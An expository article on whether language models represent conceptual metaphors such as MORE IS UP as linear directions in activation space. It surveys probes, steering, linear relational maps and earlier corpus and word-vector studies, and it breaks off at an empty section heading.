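# Whether language models encode conceptual metaphors as linear directions

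## Conceptual metaphors and directions in a language model

Conceptual metaphor theory comes from cognitive linguistics, the branch of linguistics that treats language as a product of general human thinking. Its central claim is that people understand abstract subjects such as quantity, time or love through more concrete ones such as height, money or travel. The much younger field of interpretability studies what happens inside artificial neural networks. Many interpretability researchers think a language model stores a concept as a direction in a space of numbers, so that positive sentiment, for example, lies toward one end of a line and negative sentiment toward the other. If people understand quantity through height, does a model that learned from their writing store quantity and height along related directions?

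### Metaphor as a matter of thought

*Metaphors We Live By* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003; first published in 1980) argued that metaphor is part of how people think as well as how they speak. English speakers talk of attacking a position, defending a claim, shooting down an objection, and winning or losing an argument. Lakoff and Johnson took the regularity of such phrases as evidence that speakers think of arguing partly in terms of fighting. They wrote the underlying pattern in capitals, as ARGUMENT IS WAR.

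That pattern is a conceptual metaphor, a systematic mapping by which people understand one domain of thought in terms of another. The source domain (here, war) supplies the structure that people use to understand the target domain (argument). A linguistic metaphor is a single expression that uses the mapping, such as "He shot down my proposal." One conceptual metaphor can underlie dozens of linguistic metaphors.

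Lakoff (1993), in *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, used LOVE IS A JOURNEY to show what a mapping contains. The lovers correspond to travelers, the relationship to their vehicle, their common goals to destinations, and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. The phrase in capitals is a label for this set of correspondences. The mapping carries over reasoning as well as vocabulary. Travelers whose car is stuck can try to get it moving, stay in it, or get out and walk away. When someone says "we're stuck" about a marriage, the listener understands that the couple can likewise repair it, remain in it as it is, or leave.

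Lakoff and Johnson made two claims about mappings that matter for any search inside a language model. The first is that mappings are systematic. "I'm feeling up" and "my spirits rose" both report happiness. If the second meant sadness, the two phrases would be unrelated idioms rather than examples of a HAPPY IS UP mapping. Lakoff put the number of conventional mappings in the thousands. Lakoff, Espenson and Schwartz (1991) tried to catalog them in *Master Metaphor List* and guessed that their second draft covered perhaps a fifth of the material they had.

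The other claim is that mappings extend to new expressions. People ordinarily use only parts of THEORIES ARE BUILDINGS, as when they say that a theory has foundations or that someone constructs it. They have no stock phrase about a theory's plumbing, but a reader would understand a complaint about it at once, which a memorized list of idioms would not explain. The extension has limits because every mapping is partial. In TIME IS MONEY, for example, people can spend time but cannot get it refunded.

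Most of the evidence for conceptual metaphor theory comes from language. Lakoff listed psychological experiments among his five kinds of evidence, but he relied mainly on word senses, patterns of inference and novel expressions. Psychologists still dispute how much of the theory describes what happens in people's minds.

### Scales, structures and the rising water level

Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, a journal article from the same year as the book, distinguished orientational metaphors from structural ones. An orientational metaphor lays a concept out along a line. MORE IS UP gives "my income rose" and "the number of errors is low"; GOOD IS UP gives "things are looking up" and "an all-time low." (They had a further class, ontological metaphors, which treat something intangible as an object or container, as when a tune is stuck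 in someone's mind.)

A structural metaphor applies the whole organization of one concept to another. In ARGUMENT IS WAR, the speakers become adversaries and their opinions become positions. The adversaries attack, retreat and counterattack, and the order matters because a defense responds to an attack. The argument ends in a truce, a stalemate or a surrender, and each side's purpose throughout is victory.

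In the afterword to the 2003 edition, Lakoff and Johnson withdrew the classification as artificial, arguing that all metaphors map structure and many also involve orientation. The contrast is still useful for studying the internals of language models. MORE IS UP matches two ordered scales, and a direction could plausibly represent an ordered scale. It is hard to see how a single direction could represent ARGUMENT IS WAR, which requires several roles and a sequence of events to correspond at once.

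The proposed explanation for why people associate quantity with height, rather than with width or brightness, is bodily experience. When people pour water into a glass, the level rises, and when they add stones to a pile, it gets taller. On this account, people see amount and height increase together every day, and they come to apply the association even where there is no height to see, as when they say that prices rise.

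Lakoff predicted from this account that a language might lack MORE IS UP but that none would have the reverse, LESS IS UP, and he claimed that none does. He also noted that people build the metaphor into objects such as thermometers and stock charts, from which the next generation can learn it. By 2003, Lakoff and Johnson had adopted a neural version of the account from work by Joseph Grady, Christopher Johnson and Srinivas Narayanan. In this version, when two kinds of experience keep occurring together in childhood, the brain regions that handle them are active at the same time and connections form between them. Those connections are the metaphor.

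GOOD IS UP has a less direct physical basis. Happiness goes with erect posture, serious illness forces people to lie down, and the winner of a fight usually ends up on top. Happiness, health and control are therefore all up, and because they are all good, good is up too. GOOD IS UP can conflict with MORE IS UP. "The crime rate is going up" describes more of something bad, and Lakoff and Johnson held that MORE IS UP always takes priority in such cases because its physical basis is the clearest.

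None of these origin stories is an experimental result. Lakoff and Johnson offered theirs as suggestions in 1980, and more than a decade later Lakoff still placed such explanations "in the realm of plausible accounts."

### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next piece. The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position.

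Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so every token has a running sum that passes through the whole network. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each possible next token.

The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written $h$ in the formulas below. At the start, the activation for "rose" depends on little more than the word. Some layers later it also depends on the context, so "rose" has a different activation in "prices rose" than in "the balloon rose."

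A single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode many human-interpretable concepts as directions or low-dimensional linear subspaces, though they may encode others differently. A direction is a vector of length one. The dot product of an activation and this vector measures how far the activation extends along the direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results.

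Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, formalized the idea using counterfactual pairs, which are roughly pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. They connected this formalization to the two practical uses of a direction, measuring a concept and intervening on it, and reported such directions in Meta's LLaMA-2.

### Three formulas

For measurement the usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns to read a property from activations. When the property is a yes-or-no matter, researchers commonly use a logistic probe:

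$$p(y=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weight vector $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the probability $p$ is high for examples that have the property and low for the others. The direction is $w$ scaled to length one.

There is also a recipe that needs no training, only averaging:

$$v=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}h_i-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}h_i$$

Here $P$ is the set of examples that have the property and $N$ is the set that lack it. The result is the difference-of-means vector, also known as a mass-mean direction. Suppose activations had just two numbers, and the positive examples averaged (3, 1) and the negative ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), because subtracting the averages cancels what they share. Differences unrelated to the property remain too, so if the positive examples also happen to be longer, $v$ is partly a direction for length.

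Both recipes establish that information is present in the activations. Whether the model's output depends on it is a separate matter, and steering is one way to find out:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation, and the later layers process the altered vector $h'$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward the property and a negative one pushes away from it. A small push may do nothing, while a large one produces gibberish. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a study of positive and negative emotional tone, expresses the push as a fraction of the typical length of the residual-stream vector and caps it at the strongest level at which the generated text is still coherent. A companion test, ablation, removes the part of $h$ along $v$ and measures how much worse the model does.

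### Sentiment as an example

Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, is an example of a concept that researchers have reported lies along a direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) is an early and thorough study of it. The models it tested are now old, from the GPT-2 and Pythia families with at most 2.8 billion parameters, but its sequence of tests is still instructive.

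They filled a template sentence about a movie with either positive or negative words, recorded the activations at the adjectives, and derived a sentiment direction in five ways, including the two methods above. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the logistic and difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.991, where 1 means the same direction. A random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.024 with any of the five. In ordinary web text, GPT-4 classified 80 percent of the tokens at the far ends of the difference-of-means direction as having the expected tone, with only a cursory human check.

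Negation was a harder test. In "Don't doubt it," the activation for "doubt" starts on the negative side of the line and crosses to the positive side some layers later. The activation's projection onto the difference-of-means direction flipped in 89 percent of 27 negation examples, which would not happen if the direction recorded only whether each word is positive or negative on its own.

Tigges and colleagues then took matched positive and negative prompts and swapped only the part of the activation that lies along the sentiment direction. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, swapping along the difference-of-means direction changed the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 73.9 percent on the template reviews and 27.5 percent on real movie reviews. Swapping along a random direction changed the gap by less than 1 percent on either. Ablating the sentiment direction removed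 76 percent of the above-chance accuracy in classifying real reviews. As they added larger negative multiples of the direction, the continuation of a glowing review became steadily more negative.

Studies from 2026 support the claim that a direction can measure sentiment in newer models. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) derived a positive-to-negative axis in Llama-3-8B-Instruct without using sentiment labels. A randomly chosen positive sentence scored higher on this axis than a randomly chosen negative one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a probe trained on 6,920 labeled sentences.

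Newer causal results are mixed. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model was steered toward joy or anger, none of three raters placed any of the generated texts on the wrong side of the rating scale's midpoint. But the anger texts also tended toward profanity and incoherence, so steering changed more than their emotional tone.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used a stricter control. In two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, they computed a direction for each of eight emotions by subtracting the average of the other seven from that emotion's mean activation. A probe given only a text's eight readings along these directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.66 percent accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70 percent in the larger, so the directions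 carry information about sentiment. Khan and colleagues then removed the space spanned by the eight directions and compared the effect with that of removing random spaces, adjusting the removal so that both changed the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion space reduced accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random spaces. On sentences from movie reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

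These numbers cannot be compared directly with the 76 percent reported in 2023, because the models differ, Khan and colleagues subtract the damage that a random removal causes, and their matching can leave part of the emotion component in place. Still, the size of a causal effect clearly depends a good deal on the baseline, and Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a mechanism specific to emotion.

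### Why metaphor is a harder case

Sentiment is a property of a text, so a researcher can look for its direction by sorting examples into two groups and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. A conceptual metaphor is instead a relation between two domains. Suppose a model has one direction running from low to high and another from few to many. Finding each direction separately does not show whether the model encodes MORE IS UP, because the metaphor concerns how the two are related. The question of whether language models encode conceptual metaphors as linear directions can therefore be read in more than one way, and there are decent reasons to expect either answer.

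On the bodily account, the models in these sentiment studies should have nothing to build MORE IS UP from, because they learned from text and never saw a glass fill. This is an instance of what philosophers call the grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to be connected with percepts, actions and situations in the world. *Not cheating on the Turing Test* (Alberts, 2020) considers what it would take to give artificial systems that connection, and draws on embodied theories that tie language to the kind of body its speakers have. In 1980, Lakoff and Johnson imagined a spherical being that lives outside any gravitational field and asked what UP could mean to it. They answered that this would depend on the being's physiology and its culture.

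Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of metaphor: prices rise, temperatures fall, hopes are high and morale is low. The people who wrote it have poured water and stacked boxes, and have seen height increase with quantity. A language model has no body to learn this from, but its training text uses the same verbs and adjectives for height and quantity, so it could well learn related vectors for the two. It could also keep them apart, because "prices rose" and "the balloon rose" tend to be followed by different words, and a model predicts better if it can distinguish the two uses.

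## What the claim could mean

The claim that a language model encodes a conceptual metaphor linearly could mean at least four things. The model might have a direction that separates metaphorical from literal language. Its direction for height might be nearly the same as its direction for quantity. A single matrix might map every source concept's vector to that of its target counterpart. Or the source and target domains might have the same internal arrangement in different parts of activation space, with no direction in common. Most of these can be true when the others are false, so it matters which one a measurement tests.

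The claim rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which is itself ambiguous. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A difference between two activations, the weights of a probe and a subspace are different mathematical objects, and evidence about one may not apply to another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adds that testing such a claim requires fixing the model, the layer, the dataset and the definition of the concept. The definition alone can decide the result. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers probed a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for black and white pieces were right 62 to 75 percent of the time, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent at one layer.

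### A metaphoricity direction

The claim is that the difference-of-means vector between metaphorical and literal uses works as a dividing line for any metaphor:

$$u=\mu_{\text{met}}-\mu_{\text{lit}},\qquad u\cdot h>c\ \text{ if and only if the use is metaphorical}$$

where $c$ is some fixed threshold. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, use this difference of means. They also try a looser version, in which a learned subspace of 16 or 32 dimensions takes the place of the single direction. To steer, they remove the part of the activation that lies in the subspace and put in the average part from metaphorical (or literal) examples:

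$$h'=h-RR^{\top}h+RR^{\top}\mu_{\text{target}}$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

The claim's meaning depends mostly on the words "any metaphor." If every metaphorical example resembled "prices rose" and every literal one resembled "the balloon rose," $u$ might only separate economics from physical objects. The useful test is therefore to find the direction with one set of words and try it on another, such as from temperature words ("a warm welcome" against "warm coffee") to taste words, or from adjectives to nouns. Good performance and a steering effect in unfamiliar domains would support the claim, while a direction that worked only in the domains it came from would count against it. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) argues that metaphor works domain by domain, based on four adjectives in one small model.

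Even a direction that perfectly separated metaphorical from literal language would only identify linguistic metaphors, one expression at a time. As Leto, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*, nobody can observe a conceptual metaphor directly, and the evidence for one is a group of expressions that share a source and a target. "Taxes burden the middle class" and a complaint about who carries the bulk of taxation belong to the same group, while "prices rose" belongs to a different one. A metaphoricity direction would mark all three as metaphorical without separating the two groups.

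A direction that separates metaphorical from literal uses implies none of the other three readings. Suppose each activation consisted of three numbers, for height, quantity and whether the use is metaphorical. "The balloon rose" might be (1, 0, 0) and "prices rose" (0, 1, 1). The direction (0, 0, 1) separates them perfectly, but the directions for height and quantity are at right angles, and one could rearrange the concepts within either domain without changing the third number. Conversely, if a model gave "rose" the same activation in both sentences, height and quantity would coincide completely and no direction could separate the metaphorical use from the literal one.

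### A shared axis

For a particular metaphor such as MORE IS UP, a researcher can build an axis for each domain from pairs of opposites:

$$a_{\text{up}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(v_{\text{high},j}-v_{\text{low},j}\right),\qquad a_{\text{more}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(v_{\text{many},j}-v_{\text{few},j}\right)$$

The claim is that these two vectors have a high cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) uses this construction, with ten pairs of opposites for each of 32 axes such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly.

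If the directions for "up" and "more" had a high cosine, steering along one would also change an activation's projection on the other. For example, let "up" be (1, 0) and "more" be (0.8, 0.6). Both have length one, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.8. An activation of (2, 1) has a projection on "more" of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. Steering it by one unit along "up" gives (3, 1) and raises that projection by 0.8, the cosine, to 3.0. If the cosine were zero, the projection would not change.

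So the shared axis has a causal test as well as a geometric one: push a word upward and see whether the model judges it to be more. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that spillover between their axes did grow with the cosine, and *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the vectors that Gemma 3 models assign to words. (A cosine is the same in both directions, whereas MORE IS UP runs one way, from height to quantity.)

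In a space of $d$ dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude. For the smaller Llama model that Kozlowski and Boutyline studied, which has 3,072 dimensions, that is 0.018. A cosine of 0.1 between the "up" and "more" directions would be far outside the random range, but moving a representation along "up" would still move it only a tenth as far along "more."

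Random directions are also too weak a baseline, because axes built from opposites tend to overlap whatever they are about. In that Llama model, three dimensions accounted for more than 45 percent of the variance among the 32 axes, compared with about 9 percent if the axes had been unrelated. Other scales are a better baseline, because if "up" were as close to "wet" as it is to "more," the cosine between "up" and "more" would not be evidence for MORE IS UP in particular.

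There is a further problem with cosines, which is that they depend on the coordinates. Multiply every activation in the example by

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-4/3\\0&5/3\end{pmatrix}$$

and "up" stays at (1, 0) while "more" moves to (0, 1), so the cosine drops from 0.8 to 0. No information is lost, since multiplying by the inverse matrix restores the original numbers. A probe for quantity that had weights (0.8, 0.6) needs weights (0.8, 1) to give the same readings in the new coordinates, and with those weights a unit push along "up" still raises its reading by 0.8.

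Yao and colleagues point out that a cosine depends on the choice of geometry, whereas a probe's reading stays the same under a change of geometry if the probe is adjusted to match. They accept cosines between residual-stream vectors if the researcher states that choice. Even so, spillover in a model's judgments is better evidence for a shared axis than a cosine alone.

### A linear map

A mapping in the sense of conceptual metaphor theory pairs off concepts, so one could look for a function that does the pairing. The claim is that a single matrix $W$ and a single constant vector $b$ work for every pair of source concept $s_i$ and target concept $t_i$:

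$$t_i\approx W s_i+b$$

In the simplest case, $W$ leaves vectors unchanged, and each war term maps to its argument counterpart by adding the same vector $b$. That would be a very strong result, because the difference between "attack" and "surrender" would equal the difference between "criticize" and "concede," and any axis in one domain would run parallel to its counterpart in the other. A general matrix can rotate and stretch vectors, so corresponding axes can point in entirely different directions.

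The matrix seems to matter for ordinary relations, such as that between a country and its capital. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that adding a constant vector alone worked poorly. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that, for relations between word forms, a matrix alone worked nearly as well as a matrix plus a constant vector.

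Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) show in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the fit can vary widely between relations. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation near eight example subjects, averaged the results into one map, and counted how often the map's top answer matched the model's, whether or not the model was correct. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the answers matched 87.5 percent of the time for a country's capital and 7.5 percent for a person's father. A good fit for one relation does not show that another will fit, so each conceptual metaphor would need its own test.

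For ARGUMENT IS WAR, the test would fit $W$ and $b$ on some pairs and check whether they send the remaining source concepts to the right targets. Holding pairs back is essential because *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven pairs for this metaphor, while an activation has thousands of numbers. If the eleven source vectors are linearly independent, some matrix will map them exactly onto their targets, and another will fit shuffled targets just as exactly.

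*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) tests each map for a factual relation on the fifth of the subjects held out of training. This test is harder to apply to metaphors because their correspondences are mostly one to one. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) had to drop one-to-one relations, such as capitals, from their evaluation in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* because they needed several subjects for each answer to hold some out for testing.

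With a metaphor, a researcher can instead leave the pair "surrender" and "concede" out when fitting the map, then check whether the map's output for "surrender" is closer to "concede" than to the other ten argument concepts. The comparison is needed because the constant $b$ can put every output near the middle of the argument vocabulary, and so fairly close to "concede". A random guess would be right one time in eleven, and the map fails the test if it does no better on the true pairs than on shuffled ones.

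Even if the map works, we would still not know why. Rohweder and colleagues could largely predict which relations a linear map fits well by using a score that ignores the relation (the rank correlation was 0.74 across 28 relations). The score measures what the subject's vector already makes the model likely to produce. Similarly, a map might turn "attack" into "criticize" because "attack" already has that sense in English and its vector reflects both uses.

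### A matching arrangement

The weakest geometric claim compares patterns and leaves the directions themselves alone. Call the difference between two concepts in one domain a move, so that the move from tiny to huge is the vector for "huge" minus the vector for "tiny":

$$m_{i\to j}=v_j-v_i$$

The claim is that if two moves in the source domain are more alike than two others, their counterparts in the target domain are too. Cowley and colleagues test this by computing the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between every pair of moves within each domain, then correlating the two sets of distances by rank. The test never compares a vector from one domain with a vector from the other.

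Psychologists call this kind of correspondence second-order isomorphism, a term Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman introduced in 1970. In their example, the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

Here is an invented case with three concepts from each side of IMPORTANCE IS SIZE and activations of four numbers.

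| Size | Vector | Importance | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | (0, 0, 0, 0) | trivial | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| large | (1, 0, 0, 0) | significant | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| huge | (1, 2, 0, 0) | crucial | (0, 0, 1, 2) |

In the size domain, the move from tiny to large is (1, 0, 0, 0), the move from large to huge is (0, 2, 0, 0), and the move from tiny to huge is (1, 2, 0, 0). The cosine between the first two moves is 0. The move from tiny to huge has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.447, with the first and $2/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.894, with the second. The three cosines are the same in the importance domain.

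Size moves, however, use only the first two coordinates and importance moves only the last two, so every cosine between a size move and an importance move is 0. There is no shared axis, and steering from tiny toward huge would add nothing to importance. A linear map does exist, because a matrix that swaps coordinates 1 and 2 with coordinates 3 and 4 carries each size concept onto its counterpart:

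$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Real vectors never match this exactly, so the test is whether they match better than chance. Cowley and colleagues shuffle which target concept goes with which source concept, recompute the correlation many times, and compare the true pairing with this permutation null. The null is usually well above zero, because two moves that share an endpoint resemble each other under any pairing. Small domains also limit the test, since three concepts allow only six pairings, compared with 720 for six concepts. With three concepts, even the perfect match in the table could not have a p-value below one in six.

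The table shows both a linear map and a matching arrangement, but one can exist without the other. Multiplying the third coordinate by four changes significant to (0, 0, 4, 0) and crucial to (0, 0, 4, 2). A matrix still maps size onto importance without error, but the cosine similarities 0.447 and 0.894 swap places in the importance domain, which lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5.

If every cosine matches exactly and the concepts do not all lie on one line, the two domains have the same shape, so a linear map between them must exist. A high rank correlation requires only that the cosines fall in a similar order, so it does not guarantee a map.

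### Scales, roles and strict directions

A shared axis suits scalar metaphors such as MORE IS UP and IMPORTANCE IS SIZE. For IMPORTANCE IS SIZE, Cowley and colleagues list nine pairs, from microscopic and trivial to colossal and momentous. ARGUMENT IS WAR has no single scale. Their eleven correspondences for it include pairing ally with supporter, weapon with evidence, and ceasefire with agreeing to disagree. A researcher could still compare attack minus surrender with criticize minus concede, but the cosine would cover only two of the eleven. A linear map or a matching arrangement can cover all of them.

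A matching arrangement is poorly suited to concepts that form a pure scale. If the concepts of height lay exactly on a straight line, all the vectors from lower to higher concepts would have a cosine of 1 with each other, so there would be no pattern to compare with quantity.

A representation can also be linear without being a single direction. Some models represent the days of the week around a circle, which Lee and colleagues count as evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept has a linear direction. But the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. The 16-dimensional subspace that Li and colleagues learned is likewise linear but not a single direction.

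A linear map is also different from a direction. For activations of 3,072 numbers, a direction is a vector with 3,072 entries, while the map's matrix $W$ has more than nine million. Chanin and colleagues extracted directions by inverting such maps, but they got one for each answer, such as "located in France" and "located in China," and none for the relation of being located in a country.

Strictly speaking, only a metaphoricity direction and a shared axis would count as encoding metaphor in a linear direction. Of these, only the shared axis concerns how a particular metaphor links its two domains. A cosine near zero between the height and quantity directions would rule out a shared axis for MORE IS UP, but the model could still have a perfect linear map between the two domains, as the size and importance example shows.

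## Evidence from text corpora and word vectors

Researchers looked for metaphor in large collections of text (corpora), and in word vectors computed from them, before anyone looked for it inside large language models. This earlier work shows what a model could learn from text alone, but it is not direct evidence of how current models operate. A 2016 paper is still a primary source for the idea that a matrix can represent a conceptual metaphor.

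### How often MORE IS UP appears in text

Lakoff and Johnson relied on intuition to decide which metaphors were central. Hoover (2016), in *Metaphors we may not live by*, checked several of them against the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which held 450 million words, a fifth of them from speech. His main measure, the mutual information score, compares how often two words occur within nine words of each other with how often they would do so by chance:

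$$\text{MI}=\log_2\frac{O\times N}{f_1\times f_2\times S}$$

Here $O$ is the number of times the words occur together, $N$ the size of the corpus, $f_1$ and $f_2$ the frequencies of the two words, and $S$ the total width of the window. A score of 0 means the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles that rate. Linguists usually require a score of at least 3, or eight times the chance rate, before they call a pairing established.

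"More," "less," "increase" and "decrease" all scored below zero with "up" and "down." "Prices" scored 0.77 with "up" and 1.36 with "down," or about 1.7 and 2.6 times the rate expected by chance. "Temperatures" scored −0.22 with "up." In the spoken part of the corpus, "prices" scored 2.45 with "down," still below the threshold.

More vivid words scored much higher. Of the 627 words that scored at least 3 with "prices" and were frequent enough to count, at least 100 clearly expressed MORE IS UP. The highest-scoring of these included "rock-bottom," "skyrocketing," "soaring" and "plummet." Hoover concluded that the metaphor is common in conspicuously metaphorical forms but relatively rare in the basic ones, which would be better evidence that people ordinarily understand quantity through height. He added that "soar" and "rocket" describe prices as flying, which fits poorly with the idea that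 the metaphor comes from seeing piles grow.

The measure itself partly explains the low scores. "Up" is common in English, in phrases such as "give up" and "wake up," so "prices went up" has to stand out against many chance co-occurrences. A rare word like "skyrocketing" has far fewer of these. Hoover warned that the score is very sensitive to rare words.

His results for other metaphors varied widely. Only 39 words scored at least 3 with "time," and nine of them, including "spend," "wasted" and "allotted," made up more than half of all the occurrences, which strongly supports TIME IS MONEY. For ARGUMENT IS WAR, he found five relevant words among the 100 highest-scoring words for "argument," and seven examples in a random sample of 200 uses. He found no clear case of IDEAS ARE FOOD in a sample of 200 uses of "ideas."

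Two of the three metaphors that Cowley and colleagues tested in a language model, ARGUMENT IS WAR and IDEAS ARE FOOD, may be less common in text than their fame suggests. However, Hoover acknowledged that his method can miss a metaphor that people word in many different ways. Even a metaphor found in fewer than one in 200 uses of a word could appear many thousands of times in a large model's training text.

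A model could also learn to associate "more" with "up" without seeing the two words near each other, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. If "soaring" appears near "prices" in one article and near "eagles" in another, a model has some basis for relating quantity to height.

### Verbs of rising and falling in financial news

In *Identifying Metaphor Hierarchies in a Corpus Analysis of Finance Articles*, Gerow and Keane (2012) recorded the nouns used with each of 13 verbs of upward movement and 15 of downward movement, such as "stocks" in "stocks climbed." Their corpus contained 17,713 articles, about 10.4 million words, from the *Financial Times*, the *New York Times* and the BBC.

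On average, "rise" occurred with 68 percent of the different nouns that accompanied "surge," "soar," "jump," "advance," "climb" and "rebound," while those six verbs occurred with 38 percent of the nouns that accompanied "rise." The pattern was similar for "fall" and ten narrower verbs, including "plunge" and "slip," with averages of 67 and 34 percent. Gerow and Keane took this asymmetry as evidence of a hierarchy in which "rise" and "fall" express the general metaphor and the narrower verbs express more specific versions of it.

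Frequency could explain much of the asymmetry. "Fall" occurred 39,230 times and "plummet" 443 times. A verb that is almost ninety times as common will occur with more nouns whatever it means, and the overlap measure does not correct for this. There is better support for the finding that writers use the vocabulary of height in an orderly way, describing many of the same things as rising, climbing and soaring.

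In *Identifying Metaphoric Antonyms in a Corpus Analysis of Finance Articles* (2012), Gerow and Keane tested whether they could identify verbs with opposite meanings from the nouns used with them. The ten most frequent nouns for "rise" and "fall" were the same, in the same order, starting with "index," "share" and "point." The cosine similarity between the two verbs' noun counts was 0.99. Twelve volunteers named or matched opposites for 30 words. The opposite they chose most often had the highest cosine of any candidate for 60 percent of the words, and was among the top two for 87 percent.

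But "slip" and "slide" also had a cosine of 0.99, and they mean nearly the same thing. A model trained only on which nouns go with which verbs would learn that "rise" and "fall" apply to the same quantities, but it would need the rest of the sentence to learn that they describe changes in opposite directions. Financial news also seldom describes anything physically going up, so these counts cannot show whether words for quantity are organized like words for height.

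### Adjectives as matrices

Gutiérrez, Shutova and colleagues (2016), in *Literal and Metaphorical Senses in Compositional Distributional Semantic Models*, worked with both literal and metaphorical uses of the same words. They built on an existing method that represents a noun as a vector and an adjective as a matrix that acts on it:

$$p\approx A_a\,n$$

The vector $n$ might stand for "welcome," $A_a$ for "warm," and $p$ for "warm welcome."

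The vectors came from a corpus of 4.58 billion words. For each word, the researchers counted how often each of 10,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives appeared near it. They converted the counts to mutual information scores, set negative scores to zero, and compressed each word's scores to 100 numbers. They built a vector for each phrase in the same way, treating "warm welcome", for example, as a single word. These vectors reflected how people use the phrases, so the researchers could check the matrix's predictions against them.

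To find the matrix for an adjective, they minimized the squared difference between predicted and actual phrase vectors over all the training phrases:

$$\min_{A}\ \sum_i\lVert p_i-A\,n_i\rVert^2+\text{penalty}(A)$$

The penalty discourages large entries. Without it, a matrix with 10,000 entries could fit a few hundred phrases by memorizing their quirks.

The training and test data consisted of 8,592 adjective-noun phrases, 4,601 metaphorical and 3,991 literal. The 23 adjectives came from eight source domains: temperature, light, texture, substance, clarity, taste, strength and depth. One researcher labeled every phrase by asking whether the adjective had a more basic meaning elsewhere, such as a more concrete or bodily one. A second person labeled 500 phrases, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

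The first experiment represented each adjective either with a single matrix for all its phrases or with separate matrices for its literal and metaphorical phrases. The separate matrices had fewer examples to learn from, but on held-out phrases they reduced the average error, measured as cosine distance, by 4.4 percent (p = .002). The benefit was about the same for literal and metaphorical phrases.

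Gutiérrez and colleagues took this as evidence that such adjectives have distinct but related senses rather than one abstract sense that covers both uses. But the metaphorical phrases mostly contain nouns like "welcome" and the literal ones nouns like "coffee," and two matrices fitted to different groups of nouns could do better than one even if metaphor made no difference. Splitting the phrases by noun topic would have been a useful control.

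The separate matrices also served as a classifier, which labeled a phrase metaphorical if the metaphorical matrix predicted the phrase's vector better than the literal one did. Its F-score, which combines the share of its metaphorical labels that were right with the share of metaphorical phrases it found, was 0.817. The best of four simpler methods scored 0.717 by comparing the vector of a phrase's noun with the average noun vector of each group.

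Later work makes that score less impressive. Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, trained BERT, an early transformer, on the same phrases. It scored 98.3 out of 100 with the whole phrase, 95.3 with the adjective hidden, and 65.0 with the adjective alone. If the missing adjective must be something like "warm," "heavy" or "sweet," the noun "welcome" is nearly enough to tell that the phrase is metaphorical.

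Adding these labeled phrases to a metaphor detector's training set did help on other data. In *Grasping the Finer Point* (2017), it raised the detector's F-score on a different test set to 88.3, a 36 percent reduction in error. But many phrases in that test set can also be classified from the noun alone, since hiding the adjective lowered BERT's score there only from 87.4 to 80.9. This weakness in the Gutiérrez phrases matters for later work because Li and colleagues used them in their steering experiments.

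### From literal to metaphorical with one matrix

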